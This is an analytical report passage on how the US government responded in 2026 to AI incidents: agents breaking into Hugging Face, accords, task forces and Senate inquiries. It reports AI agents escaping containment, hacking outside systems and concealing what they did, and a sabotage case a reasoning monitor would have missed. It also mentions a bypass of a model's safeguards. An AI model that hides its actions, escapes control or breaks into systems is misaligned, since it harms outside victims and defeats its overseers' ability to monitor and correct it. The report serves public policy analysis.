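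Anthropic tested a new system that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that the system would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the situation as having no real stakes. However, Anthropic's live monitors, which can block a dangerous action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

Anthropic also warned in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Securities law requires companies to describe serious risks before they sell shares to the public, and Trump's 2025 orders did not change that. But this requirement is meant to protect investors, so a regulator who reads such a warning checks whether the company has described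 the risk properly and has no power to make the model safer.

### Washington's response to the break-ins

Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* that the White House was "monitoring" the attack on Hugging Face two days after OpenAI disclosed it. The White House also invited AI companies to review the new testing framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Trump's June order had already set the framework's deadline, so the invitation was probably not a response to the attack.

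*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy and that technology companies offered ideas for keeping their federal contracts. Officials were generally willing to intervene. Three days before OpenAI's disclosure, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration was controlling who could buy finished models while doing little, at least publicly, about models that had caused harm inside the companies' own tests.

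State officials acted sooner than Congress. Mack (2026) reported in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* that by 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. That step takes little effort but stops a company from deleting evidence before an investigation starts.

The Senate inquiries began about seven weeks after the disclosure. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI's agents had concealed what they were doing. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation the next day. "The American people deserve to know the details of what went on," he wrote, according to Axios. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and pointed to recent warnings about existential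 risk. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) described the two separate inquiries as signs of growing concern in Washington that AI could escape human control.

Both senators acted after journalists and outside investigators had added detail to OpenAI's initial disclosure. The added detail showed that the agents had tried to hide, which the company's account had not shown.

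### Trump's accord with the developers

On 14 September, five days after Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign an agreement on AI safety.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, carries the signatures of leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

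- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board that receives the others' reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The accord covers more than Trump's June order on voluntary review. It refers to biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones, and to whether models do what their developers intend. It also calls for companies to prevent their models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways, which four signatories had recently failed to do. A team that regularly checked the test environments might have noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's exercises months earlier.

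All of the reports go to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires anyone to report a problem to the government, and no official can enforce the promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, and David Sacks treated it as proof that they were accepting responsibility. The text says the measures might one day become law, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

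On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If that is right, the problem was how executives handled warnings they already had. An independent board committee could help if such warnings reach it and its members are willing to overrule the executives.

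### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, called Clayton the "AI czar", an informal title Sacks once held. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

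Trump assigned the group to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. It is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Trump did not include dangerous models in the group's stated purpose, although the group could address them.

The task force's members keep the powers of their own agencies and gain direct access to the president, which could speed up a decision in an emergency. It adds no legal authority over developers.

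By early December the force appeared to have published neither a procedure for developers to report incidents nor any findings on the break-ins. Incident reporting was one of Michael's duties on the force, and it was where the summer had exposed the clearest gap. Two months is a short time for a new body, so the lack of publications is only weak evidence of reluctance. Meanwhile CAISI, whose staff could check a developer's account, was coming under closer White House control, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

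Trump's language softened further in early November. He said "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

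These statements are consistent if Trump used "guardrails" to mean voluntary measures like the accord. He had stopped treating the danger as imaginary, at least in public, but he still did not want a law that would give officials much power to address it.

### What might predict a response

| Date | Disclosure or finding | Reported harm to outsiders | Federal executive response |
|---|---|---|---|
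| May 2025 | Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 needs stronger weapons safeguards | None | None on record |
| July 2025 | OpenAI takes a similar precaution for ChatGPT agent | None | None on record |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces the hacking abilities of Mythos | None | Meetings with banks and developers, then the June order |
| June 2026 | Amazon researchers get around Fable 5's safeguards | None | Export controls that took the model offline |
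| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Monitoring |
| July to October 2026 | Further incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI | Yes | Voluntary accord and task force |

Officials reacted to the risk of hacking but not to the risk of biological weapons, so the kind of risk seems to matter. But the biological warnings also came a year earlier, and officials could have ignored them simply because they were much less certain. In 2025 both developers were guarding against a danger they had not confirmed, whereas Anthropic's announcement of Mythos came with real software flaws that other companies could check.

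Actual harm made less difference to the federal response than one might expect. Commerce acted against Fable 5 without any public report that someone had used the bypass in an attack, while the break-ins had victims but led to no comparable order. This is partly because taking a product offline protects people from its future users, whereas the break-ins happened during tests that the companies could stop themselves. Anthropic stopped its own tests within hours of finding a problem.

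Commerce kept its power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act. It could still have tried to use that power, without a new law, to make every frontier developer search its test records as Anthropic had done. This would have been worth doing, because nobody knew about the January incident until the company looked a second time. There is no public sign that Commerce considered such a survey.

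Public pressure explains the autumn's change in tone better than it explains the spring's actions. The response to Mythos began within days, when few voters had heard of the model, because the Treasury secretary feared for the banks. By September the pressure was broader. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July, asking the government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, according to Axios' December report *AI leaders beg*. These requests from people building AI made it difficult to argue that only its opponents want rules. Trump nevertheless chose an accord under which the companies would police themselves.

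On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). This gave politicians a reason to appear less close to the AI industry. But opponents were mainly concerned about electricity bills, water and pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), so the results are poor evidence that voters want frontier models tested.

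The administration's relations with Anthropic explain less of the federal response than they seemed to in June. Anthropic was out of favour with the administration when Commerce shut down Fable 5, and as late as September Basu called Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. Yet the administration did not single Anthropic out over its four incidents. Amodei signed the same accord as the others, and a Republican senator led an investigation into OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House.

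With so few cases and several possible causes changing at once, no explanation is certain. The most plausible is that officials act when a specific product is reaching customers, the danger is easy to demonstrate, and a senior official has something definite to protect. A biological warning could meet all three conditions. By August 2026, OpenAI was treating new versions of its main ChatGPT models as "High" for biological, chemical and cyber risk, and it offered one of them to free users.
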